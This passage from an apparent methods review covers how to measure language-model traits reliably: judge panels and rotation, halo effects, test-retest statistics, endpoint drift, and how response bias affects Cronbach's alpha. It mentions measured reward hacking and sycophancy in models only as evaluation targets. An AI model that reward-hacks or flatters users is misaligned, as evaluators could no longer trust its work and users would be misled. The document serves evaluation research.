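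Slater and colleagues also had the same three judges score one set of reward-hacking conversations twice, once on a scale from 1 to 10 and once with a yes-or-no question. On the 10-point scale, giving the auditor a library of real code clearly lowered reward hacking in three of four combinations of auditor and tested model. With the yes-or-no question, the differences were in the same direction but not statistically significant. A coarse scale can therefore hide a difference that a finer scale detects.

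Keough's four judges disagreed most about moderate sycophancy. For each reply, Keough averaged each judge's scores and took the gap between the highest and lowest averages. The gap averaged 0.14 points for replies the original judge had scored as clean, 1.66 for moderately sycophantic replies and 0.63 for severe ones. A test full of blatant flattery and plain refusals would therefore overstate how well judges agree about hedged praise.

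A judge model that agrees with humans on verdicts may still disagree with them on scores. On 73 replies, Keough's main judge agreed with the human verdicts with a kappa of 0.78, but its sycophancy scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the average human scores. The human panel is weak evidence because it had only five raters, including Keough and three family members. The judge's own votes also varied on all 73 replies, which would tend to lower the correlation.

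Keough used three votes from one judge for the main scores. This design does not reduce the noise from differences between judges, which made up about half of the noise in the four-judge sample.

### Rotating the judges

Having several judges rate every answer multiplies the number of ratings needed. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating the judges instead. The first answer goes to judge A, the second to judge B and so on through the panel, then back to A. Each answer needs only one rating, and every judge rates the same number of answers.

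Their argument treats each rating of a model as a sum:

rating = model's true level + scenario effect + answer effect + judge's bias + residual

The judge's bias is fixed, while the scenario and answer effects and the residual are random errors. If a researcher draws K judges from a panel of P and has each of them rate everything, bias contributes this much to the variance of the final score:

variance of the judges' biases / K × (P − K) / (P − 1)

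The number of scenarios does not appear in the formula, so testing more scenarios cannot reduce this error. The error reaches zero only when K equals P, when the whole panel is used. Rotation uses the whole panel with only one rating per answer, and it gives each judge's bias equal weight, so the biases cancel.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on the 80 MT-Bench questions, which measure general quality. Three models answered each question ten times, and five judges rated every answer from 1 to 10, giving 12,000 scores in total. Three of the judges were the tested models themselves. These are the average scores those three gave:

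| Tested model | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.10 |

Qwen ranked itself first, but its scores for the three models were not statistically distinguishable. GPT-5.2 scored itself 2.6 points higher than Qwen, while the Llama judge scored GPT-5.2 only 0.4 points higher. Each judge was harsher towards some models than others, so the judges differed in more than overall severity. Across all five judges, a single judge's bias could differ by up to about 1.7 points between two models.

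They then drew thousands of smaller samples from the scores to compare ways of assigning judges. With five ratings per question, rotation reduced the variance by about 30% to 35% compared with picking a judge at random for each answer. The next table shows the results of their formulas for Qwen 2.5 7B, with five ratings for each of the 80 questions.

| Assignment | Standard error for these 80 questions | Standard error for questions of this kind |
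|---|---|---|
| One judge rates five answers to each question | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| All five judges rate one answer to each question | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| A random judge rates each of five answers | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| The judges take turns over five answers | 0.066 | 0.153 |

Most of the gain comes from using several judges instead of one. Rotation does better than random assignment, but the difference is small for a claim about questions of this kind in general, because most of the remaining error in such a claim comes from the choice of questions. Rotation still requires nothing extra, so there is little reason to assign judges at random.

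The biases cancel because Zhu and colleagues define them to add up to zero. They define a model's "true level" as its average rating from this panel, so if all five judges rate flattery as warmth, rotation leaves that error in the score. Their test confirms that the biases cancel, but it can't show whether the panel's average is accurate, because it also treats that average as the truth. Rotation can also leave some favouritism in the scores. If one of five judges adds a point to a model from its own developer, that model's score is still 0.2 points too high, while a model whose developer has no judge on the panel gets no such increase.

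Other studies suggest that judges do share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges on a labelling task. If n judges' errors correlate at r, the number of independent judges that would give as much information is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For these nine judges, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the roughly 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and finds that mixing model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. Both studies could count errors because the items had reference answers. Trait ratings rarely have them, so researchers need human ratings to check whether a whole panel errs in the same direction.

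### When one judge scores two traits

Independent errors in two trait scores weaken the correlation between them. But a judge that rates both traits may make the same error in each rating, which can create a correlation where none exists. One form of this is what psychologists call the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression of one quality affects ratings of the others.

Suppose sycophancy and inaccuracy are unrelated across a set of replies. In each score, 60% of the variance comes from the trait, 20% from the judge's overall impression of the reply, which affects both scores equally, and 20% from separate errors. The shared impression alone produces a correlation of 0.20 between the scores. Correcting for unreliability increases the error, because dividing 0.20 by a reliability of 0.60 gives 0.33.

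Keough found a rank correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness in the Gemini models' replies. The judge scored both traits, along with refusal, in a single call, and nobody checked the replies against outside facts. Keough therefore cautions that a halo effect cannot be distinguished from a real link between flattering users and telling them falsehoods, and says only that the two ratings rise together within one judge's assessments. The correlation also depends on few replies, since 94% had the best possible truthfulness score.

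Reply length could produce a shared error in the same way, if it affects a judge's ratings of both traits. In Keough's four-judge sample, longer replies received slightly higher sycophancy scores (a correlation of 0.18). The judges may be biased by length, or longer replies may contain more flattery. For requests for praise, the correlation was −0.16, so a general tendency to score longer replies higher can't be the whole explanation.

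Human raters also show halo between their ratings of different qualities. In Keough's human panel, a rater's scores for sycophancy and for refusal (with the scale reversed) correlated at 0.71, while the main judge's scores for the same 73 replies correlated at 0.07. *LLM Judges as Raters* measures halo in judges and people rating two sets of essays. On the first set, the median for the judges was 0.19, and the two human raters scored 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median for the judges was 0.37, and the human raters scored 0.53 and 0.59.

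A simple precaution is to ask about one trait per call, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does to avoid halo effects. This stops the judge's reasoning about one trait from influencing its rating of the next, but the text's length or tone may still affect each rating. Using a different judge for each trait removes more of the shared error, as long as the judges don't have the same biases.

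When a study compares models, the researcher can also take the sycophancy scores from one half of the items and the truthfulness scores from the other half. A single reply then can't affect both scores, although a judge's bias toward one model's style still can. The strongest check for truthfulness is to compare the replies with known facts, which keeps the judge's bias out of that score.

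## What do test-retest figures for language models show?

In research on people, test-retest reliability is usually the correlation between two sets of scores that the same people obtained weeks apart. Papers on language models use the term for several different calculations, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Lin defines it as consistency across independent runs with the same prompt and settings, so no time needs to pass between runs. A related term, "stability", is also poorly defined, according to Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025). In *Humanizing LLMs*, a survey of psychological tests for language models, they use it to mean whether scores stay consistent after a change of temperature or further training.

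### Five calculations under one name

| What the researcher calculates | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one model's scores over runs | How far the score would move if the test were run again |
| Correlation of many models' scores between runs | Whether the models would keep their order |
| Correlation of one model's answers between runs, across items or traits | Whether the model's profile would keep its shape |
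| Share of variance due to an assigned persona | Whether the scores can tell the personas apart |
| Difference between one hosted model's scores on two dates | Whether the model behind the name has changed |

The correlation across items is easy to mistake for the correlation across models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* gives each model the same questionnaires five times, correlates its answers across items for each of the ten pairs of runs, and averages the results. This correlation can be high even if every model has the same profile and the test can't distinguish between them, because almost any model will agree that it tries to be helpful and disagree that it enjoys cruelty.

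The test-retest figure also depends on how many answers go into each score. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models a large set of questionnaires in which some statements appeared twice. For three statements with identical prompts, the two answers matched 70.5% of the time and correlated at 0.55. Another 35 statements appeared in two questionnaires with the same rating scale, and the models' averages over those 35 correlated at 0.915 between the two appearances.

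People's answers to single items are not much steadier. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), 2,058 people answered 49 items twice, about four weeks apart, and their answers correlated at 0.61.

### The intraclass correlation

Many papers report an intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates reliability from repeated scores. In its simplest form it is:

ICC = variance between objects / (variance between objects + error variance)

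The objects are whatever the scores are meant to tell apart, such as models or personas. The ICC can handle more than two runs at once, unlike an ordinary correlation. Its versions differ in how they treat a shift in all the scores between runs.

Suppose three models score 2, 3 and 4 in one run and 3, 4 and 5 in the next. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the ICC for consistency are both 1, because the models keep their order and spacing. The ICC for absolute agreement is lower because it counts the one-point rise as error. The variance between models is 1 and the variance between runs is 0.5, so it is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67.

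Now suppose the second run gives 1, 3 and 5 instead. The Pearson correlation is still 1, but the ICC for consistency falls because the gaps between models have doubled. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* uses this version, which for k runs is:

ICC = (MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (k − 1) × MS_E)

MS_R is k times the variance of the objects' averages. MS_E, the residual mean square, measures the variation left after allowing for each object's average and each run's average. Here MS_R is 4.5 and MS_E is 0.5, so the ICC is 4/5, or 0.80.

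Consistency is enough for ranking models tested under the same conditions, but a developer comparing a score with a fixed threshold needs absolute agreement. *Elder-Sim* (2026), which tests simulated elderly people, uses absolute agreement and the conventional labels: poor below 0.50, moderate up to 0.74, good up to 0.89 and excellent from 0.90. These labels can mislead because the same test can be rated excellent for one group of models and poor for another.

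### The same noise can give 0.80 or 0.10

Suppose a model's trait score has a standard deviation of 0.3 points from run to run. If the true scores of a varied group of models have a standard deviation of 0.6, the reliability of a single run is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.3²), or 0.80. If the true scores of close variants of one model have a standard deviation of 0.1, the reliability is 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.10.

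Averaging over runs raises both figures:

| Runs averaged | Varied models | Close variants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 36 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Two papers could therefore report reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.10 for the same questionnaire and both be correct. A developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning has made a model slightly more sycophantic would need 36 runs of each variant to match the reliability that one run gives for the varied group. A paper should report the standard deviation over runs as well as the reliability, so that readers can work out the reliability for their own group of models.

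### Contreras's questionnaire

Contreras reports some of the highest retest figures for language models, with correlations between runs ranging from 0.965 to 0.994. The study covered 25 models from 17 developers. Factor analysis reduced its 240 statements to 100, which measure five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

These correlations compare each model's average over runs 1 to 15 with its average over runs 16 to 30. Correlations between single runs would be lower. If the errors in separate runs are independent, a correlation r between 15-run averages implies a single-run reliability of r / (15 − 14r). The table also shows this estimate and the correlation between the questionnaire scores and human ratings of the models' behaviour, before and after correction for unreliability.

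| Trait | 15-run averages | Single run, estimated | Human ratings | Human ratings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.991 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.965 | 0.65 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.975 | 0.72 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.992 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.994 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Deference has the lowest reliability, but its scores are no noisier than those for responsiveness. Contreras gives the standard deviation between models as 0.32 points for deference and 0.66 for responsiveness. Combined with the reliabilities, these imply a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.23 points for deference and 0.24 for responsiveness. Deference has lower reliability because the models' scores are closer together. Every model rejected a deferential description of itself, scoring between 1.01 and 1.98 on the five-point scale.

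The figures also cover a very short period. Contreras originally planned a second wave of testing, but split the existing runs instead, reasoning that each answer came from a separate conversation with no memory of the others. The two designs are equivalent only if the hosted models stay the same between waves. All the questionnaire answers date from March 19 to 26, 2026, so the study can't show whether they would have been the same in May.

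High repeatability did not mean that scores agreed across question formats. Scores from the statements and the multiple-choice scenarios had an average correlation of −0.067, so the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders. The scenario scores are probably less reliable, because each of the 12 tendencies had only five scenarios, compared with 20 statements. But measurement error could reduce a strong correlation to near zero only if the scenario scores were almost all noise.

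The scores also predicted behaviour poorly, correlating at only 0.09 on average with human ratings of the models' replies. People rated 300 of the 2,500 replies. Their ratings were noisy, with reliabilities from 0.31 to 0.62, but they contained information about the models, since they correlated at 0.51 on average with the ratings of three judge models. The questionnaire did little better when word counts replaced raters, as self-described verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the length of the replies.

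Contreras corrected the correlations in the table using the correlation between halves of the runs as the questionnaire's reliability. That figure leaves out error from the choice of statements and the wrapper. If the reliability were only 0.50 once the statements and wrapper could vary, the corrected correlation would rise from 0.26 to 0.37 for responsiveness and move from −0.18 to −0.25 for guardedness. Guardedness would still not be a useful predictor.

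Contreras also describes a scoring mistake that no retest would have caught. An earlier version of the analysis did not reverse the scores for statements that ran against each trait, and the resulting guardedness score correlated at −0.42 with the correct one. The same mistake would recur in every run, so the wrong scores could have been just as repeatable as the right ones.

### Are people more stable than models?

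Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, conclude that language models' personality scores are much less stable than people's. They gave 60 adults aged 18 to 30 a Chinese Big Five questionnaire, a Myers-Briggs questionnaire and five reworded versions of these, then repeated all seven after two weeks. Correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.716 to 0.931. Four models (ChatGLM3-6B, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B) took the same questionnaires 100 times each, and their scores had variances from 0.97 to 14.62.

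The comparison sets correlations for people beside variances for models, but these are different quantities and can't be compared directly. The study says that the variance for an individual person "approached zero", but the high correlations do not imply this. For extraversion, people's scores correlated at 0.889. If those scores had a standard deviation of 8 points on the 12-to-60 scale, the error variance would be 8² × (1 − 0.889), or 7.1. The models' variances on the same scale were 5.1 for ChatGLM and GPT-4o, 5.9 for DeepSeek and 10.6 for Llama.

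A fairer comparison uses the same kind of coefficient for both. The published means and variances are enough to calculate how reliably one run would tell the four models apart on the original Big Five questionnaire:

| Trait | 60 people, two weeks apart | Four models, single run |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.93 |
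| Openness | 0.86 | 0.87 |

On this measure, the models do at least as well as people on four of the five traits. This is weak evidence that models are more stable, because four models are too few to estimate the variance between models precisely, and the two large and two small ones scored very differently. The result does show that the study's conclusion depends on the choice of statistic.

Two weeks also gave people time to change or to forget their earlier answers, while the models' runs were separate draws under fixed conditions. The source of the models' variation isn't entirely clear, since Wang and colleagues say they kept the random seeds fixed, which would normally remove most of it. In their data, the variances were generally smaller for the two large models than for the two small ones.

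### Personas between conversations

*Stable Personas* tested whether a model assigned a persona plays the same character in a new conversation. The personas were descriptions of people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and a default condition had no persona. Seven models described a typical workday and rated themselves on a 12-item scale scored from 0 to 36, with three wordings of each description and 50 separate conversations per combination.

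The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-ratings, the model for 0.3% and the wording for 0.5%. The remaining 6.8% includes variation between conversations. The personas were designed to be far apart, with average scores of 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0, so even fairly noisy scores would separate them. The same scores might not separate two people with moderate symptoms that differ only slightly.

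Wording also had a large effect that its small figure doesn't reflect. For the moderate persona, the average self-rating was 15.1 when the description used numerical ratings and 21.1 when it used ordinary text. For the high persona, the averages were 30.1 with numerical ratings and 28.2 with ordinary text. The analysis assumed that a wording shifts every persona by the same amount, so these opposite shifts partly cancelled and the rest was counted in the unexplained 6.8%.

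In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had six models play five patients from published case reports, whose real questionnaire scores were known. For five of the models, the standard deviation between conversations was only 2% to 4% of the average score. In 30% of item-condition combinations, the model gave the same answer in all 50 conversations.

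But the models consistently overstated severity, with average scores 0.7 to 1.8 points too high on a scale from 0 to 6. The mildest patient had a real score of 2.64, and the models gave averages from 4.08 to 5.37. They rated concern about weight and body shape near the maximum for every patient, regardless of the details in the case report.

The patient accounted for only 14% of the variance in these scores and the model for 49%, whereas the persona accounted for 92.3% in the ADHD study. The patient's share was low because all five patients had eating disorders and the models gave them similar scores. This low share does not mean that the answers changed much from one conversation to the next.

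### Drift within a conversation

A persona that is stable between conversations may still fade during a long one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews work by Li and colleagues (2024), who found that prompt instructions lose influence as a conversation grows, with significant drift within eight rounds. They suggested that the model gives the original instruction less weight as other text accumulates.

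In *Stable Personas*, ratings by observers (judge models) declined but self-ratings did not, and the size of the decline varied between models. Observers' ratings of the high persona fell by 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 but by only 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their ratings of the moderate persona also fell, by 2.4 points on average.

Self-ratings may hold steady because the persona description is still in the prompt when the model fills in the questionnaire, so the model can answer from it. The observers see only the conversation. Their lower ratings could also have other causes, as the paper acknowledges. The conversation may have moved away from topics that reveal symptoms, or the judge models may rate longer texts differently.

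Drift can strengthen a persona as well as weaken it. In the eating-disorder study, self-rated severity rose slightly, by 0.08 to 0.22 points, over nine exchanges in four of five models, which moved the scores further from the real ones.

Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three models' internal activity along a direction associated with their usual assistant persona, in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to that persona when coding or writing but moved well away from it in conversations about therapy or philosophy. *ContextEcho* (2026) did find drift in coding, but in much longer sessions. Among 23 recent models, some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Summarising the earlier conversation to save space did not reliably restore the usual persona, but inserting a reminder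 exchange of about 78 tokens moved all the models back towards it.

A test that starts a new conversation for every item cannot detect drift within a conversation. To measure that drift, a researcher has to score the same conversation at several points, preferably using the model's behaviour as well as its self-ratings.

### The same model name, weeks apart

Most people use language models through a company's servers, and the company can change what runs there. In an early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews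 both studies and notes that none of the drift studies it covers reports the smallest change it could have detected.

A model name that includes a date is supposed to refer to a fixed version, and Lin recommends using one. But *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports different results from the endpoint "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" in May and June 2026. An index of how much GPT-4o, as an evaluator, influenced another agent's preferences averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions in May and was exactly zero in all eight in June. The paper concludes that an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation.

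The difference is far too large to be chance variation between repetitions, but its size doesn't establish its cause. Eight identical zeros could also come from a change in how the service formats its replies or handles requests. Either way, anyone who relies on the score has the same practical problem.

One measure can also change between tests while another stays the same, so a steady score on one trait is poor evidence that a model's other traits have stayed the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and again in August, with the same version and settings. An index of the effect of option order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the index for changing the verb in the question stayed at −0.273. The model also began to refuse two questions about veterinary decisions. The option-order estimate is imprecise because it is based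 on 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found a similar drop.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the best indication of how common such changes are. It checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, recording the probabilities for a single token, and found that undisclosed changes were widespread. One provider's 14 endpoints changed nine times in a combined 4.1 years, or about 2.2 times per endpoint per year. If changes occur randomly at that rate, an endpoint has roughly a 30% chance of changing during a two-month study. Many of these changes may be too small to affect a trait score. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it works only where the provider reveals token probabilities.

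Scores may also vary over much shorter periods. The AI company Scale reports that results from identical evaluations with judge models differed by 10% to 15% from one day to the next. Its article gives few details of the method, so it is unclear how much of the difference is ordinary sampling error.

To detect drift, a researcher has to compare the change between dates with the variation between runs on one date. If a score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.3 and the researcher averages ten runs on each date, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/10), or 0.13 points. A change of less than about 0.26 points could easily be chance. With more runs on each date, the researcher could detect smaller changes, but two dates aren't enough to tell a lasting change from an unusual day.

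The judge model may also have changed, since it too often runs on a company's servers. Researchers can check by saving the replies from the first date and having the judge rate them again on the second. If the old replies get different scores, at least some of the apparent drift comes from the judge.

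## Does high internal consistency show that a trait has been measured?

Internal consistency is how strongly the items of one scale vary together. A high value means that something affects all the answers. It may be the trait, but it may also be a tendency to agree with statements, choose high numbers or give the most flattering answer.

### Alpha and omega

The most common index is Cronbach's alpha, which compares the variance of the total score with the variances of the separate items. The scorer flips the reverse-keyed items first. For k items:

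α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If the items rise and fall together, the total varies more than that, and alpha moves towards 1. If they tend to move in opposite directions, the total varies less, and alpha is negative.

When the items have equal variances, alpha depends only on their number and their average correlation, r:

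α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A long scale can have a high alpha even if its items are weakly related. An average correlation of 0.10 between items gives an alpha of 0.53 with ten items and 0.87 with 60.

McDonald's omega comes from factor analysis. In its simplest form, each answer is the sum of a common factor, multiplied by that item's loading, and an error. If the factor has a variance of 1, then:

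ω = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances)

Alpha assumes that every item reflects the common factor equally strongly, while omega allows the strength to differ between items. Neither coefficient shows what the common factor is, so a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content can raise both.

### What counts as a respondent

Alpha, like any reliability coefficient, depends on the respondents being measured, which may be different models, repeated runs of one model, or prompted personas.

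| Respondents | What a high alpha means |
|---|---|
| Different models | Models that score high on one item tend to score high on the others |
| Runs of one model | Chance variation in a run affects many items together |
| Prompted personas | The model gives each persona a similar level of the trait on every item |

Alpha is especially misleading when the respondents are repeated runs of one model. If the model answers each item in a new conversation, the chance errors on different items are independent, so alpha across runs will be close to zero even if the model's score hardly changes. If it answers all the items in one conversation, alpha may be high merely because the model copies its earlier answers, as some models did in Sandhan and colleagues' experiments.

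*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting varied answers from a single model. One changed the temperature, seed and system prompt, and the other assigned 30 personas. Across 11 models, the personas roughly doubled the spread of openness scores. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire in a separate conversation under the same conditions, the two sets of openness scores correlated at 0.01 under the first method and 0.61 with personas. The questionnaire's apparent reliability therefore depended on what the researchers used as respondents.

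### The main positive evidence

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues reported in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) that some models' personality scores are both reliable and valid. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, has the same main conclusions about 18 models.

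The researchers created 1,250 simulated respondents per model by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the rating scale. One biography describes someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. Each respondent rated 300 Big Five statements, 60 per trait, and 119 items from other questionnaires, with each item in a separate prompt.

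The table gives the lowest and highest alpha across the five traits for some of the models.

| Model | Trained to follow instructions | Lowest alpha | Highest alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | −0.55 | 0.67 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Yes | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | −0.63 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Yes | 0.76 | 0.85 |
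| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Yes | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Yes | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Instruction training made the largest difference. Among instruction-trained models, alpha generally rose with size, although Llama 2-Chat showed no increase beyond 13 billion parameters.

The length of the scales helps explain the high values. With 60 items, an alpha of 0.97 requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.35. Llama 2-Chat 7B's alpha for extraversion, 0.83, is usually labeled good but requires an average correlation of just 0.08.

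The scores also agreed with those from a second Big Five questionnaire. For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. But scores for different traits also correlated, at 0.42 on average, so the simulated respondents differed partly in something that affected several traits.

These alphas show that GPT-4o's 60 separate ratings consistently reflect differences between prompts, but not that GPT-4o has a stable level of extraversion without a biography, or that the questionnaire can distinguish GPT-4o from another model. The 1,250 respondents are also less varied than their number suggests, because each biography appears 25 times. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that their personas do not vary randomly enough for conventional factor analysis, which they report only as an exploratory check.

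Simulated respondents can be too consistent. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires as real Lithuanian employees, then compared the results with the employees' own answers. The models used less of the rating scale, with a standard deviation within each respondent of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for the employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that such overly coherent answers make alpha and omega look better than the human data justify. Prediction formulas fitted to the simulated data also did worse on real employees, on average, than guessing the mean.

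PaLM 62B, the model without instruction training, had an omega of 1.00 for all five traits, although its alpha for conscientiousness was −0.55. Its answers were therefore highly systematic, but they did not follow the direction of the items. This could happen if the model tended to give high ratings under some prompts and low ratings under others, whatever the statement, because software for omega may flip items that run against the common factor.

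### How response bias changes alpha

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe an answer x as a combination of trait, response bias and noise:

x = m + s × (θ − m) + b + e

Here m is the midpoint of the rating scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is its response bias and e is noise. The sign s is +1 for a forward-keyed item, on which agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. A higher trait level raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed items, while response bias shifts both in the same direction.

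Suppose a model has a neuroticism of 3.2 on a five-point scale and a bias of 0.8 towards high numbers. On average it will give 4.0 to forward-keyed items such as "I worry about things" and 3.6 to reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool". Flipping the reverse-keyed answers turns the 3.6 into 2.4. The model's neuroticism score is then 4.0 on a test with only forward-keyed items, 2.4 with only reverse-keyed items, and 3.2 with equal numbers of both.

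The effect on alpha follows from the same equation. After flipping, a forward-keyed answer is θ + b + e and a reverse-keyed answer is θ − b − e. If trait, bias and noise are independent, then:

- two items keyed the same way have a covariance of Var(θ) + Var(b)
- two items keyed in opposite ways have a covariance of Var(θ) − Var(b)

On a balanced scale of k items, each item has k/2 − 1 other items keyed the same way and k/2 keyed the opposite way. Bias adds Var(b) to its covariance with each item keyed the same way and subtracts Var(b) from its covariance with each item keyed the opposite way. These contributions sum to −Var(b) across the k − 1 other items, so bias contributes an average of −Var(b)/(k − 1) to the covariance between items.

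If the respondents do not differ in the trait at all, this negative amount is the whole of the average covariance, and alpha is:

α = −k / (k − 1) × Var(b) / Var(e)

The next table applies the model to a ten-item scale. Each item has a variance of 1, of which 0.7 is noise. The other 0.3 comes entirely from the trait, equally from trait and bias, or entirely from bias.

| Reverse-keyed items | Trait only | Trait and bias equally | Bias only |
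|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.24 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.61 | −0.48 |

Without reverse-keyed items, alpha is 0.81 whether respondents differ in the trait or only in their bias. A scale with a higher alpha can also be a worse measure of the trait. In the middle column, reverse-keying half of the items raises the trait's share of the variance in total scores from 41% to 68%, because balanced keying cancels the bias in the total, but it lowers alpha from 0.81 to 0.61.

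### Bias and trait in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues applied this statistical model to 56 instruction-tuned language models, treating each as one respondent. Forty-six had open weights and 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including Claude and GPT-5.4 models. The language models completed 29 instruments: the five scales of the 300-item Big Five questionnaire used by Serapio-García and colleagues, and 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking. The human data came from 20,993 people who completed the personality questionnaire and 1,507 who completed the risk instruments.

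To separate trait from bias, the researchers averaged each respondent's unflipped answers to the forward-keyed items and, separately, to the reverse-keyed items. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on one kind will have low averages on the other. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages will be high or low together. With many items per average, the correlation between the two, ρ, gives the share of the combined trait and bias variance that comes from bias:

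bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

Across the five traits, the correlation for people ranged from −0.82 to −0.69, which gives a bias share of 9% to 16%. For the models it ranged from 0.61 to 0.81, which gives a bias share of 81% to 90%. Five models each answered every statement with the same number. Without those models, the correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, which implies a bias share of about 78% to 87%.

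Meyer and colleagues found that some models were biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so a general tendency to agree, like that reported in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, can't explain these results.

Internal consistency depended almost entirely on the share of items that were reverse-keyed. Across the 29 instruments, that share correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was near zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. The pattern was the same in behavioural tasks and questionnaires. In a choice between lotteries, for example, a model that always picks option B will look consistently risk-seeking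 if B is always the risky lottery.

The pattern held in ten variations of the procedure, including one that reversed the order of the answer options for every item. This reversal can change the direction of a model's bias, but the bias still affects all the items alike, so it raises their correlations. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the options for only half of the items, an untested approach that might separate trait from bias without requiring new statements.

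These results are compatible with the high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues found. In the Big Five questionnaire that both groups used, 40% to 60% of the statements for each trait are reverse-keyed, so a bias towards high or low numbers would have reduced alpha. The simulated respondents must therefore have differed in how they responded to the statements' content, whereas the 56 models, which had no biographies, differed mainly in how they used the scale.

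### How far the finding reaches

The bias share of 81% to 90% describes the differences between these 56 models, not how much of a single model's answer is determined by bias. Like a reliability, it depends on how much the models differ in the trait. If their biases have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the bias share is 80% when the standard deviation of their trait levels is 0.15 points and 20% when it is 0.6 points.

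The bias share may also be lower for the most capable models. The ten proprietary models had smaller biases than the open ones, and the difference was statistically significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median for individual people on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was roughly double the median on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to estimate the bias share in this group reliably, and Meyer and colleagues tested them in April and May 2026, before the newest models were released. Among the open models, bias fell only slightly with size, and the trend was not statistically significant.

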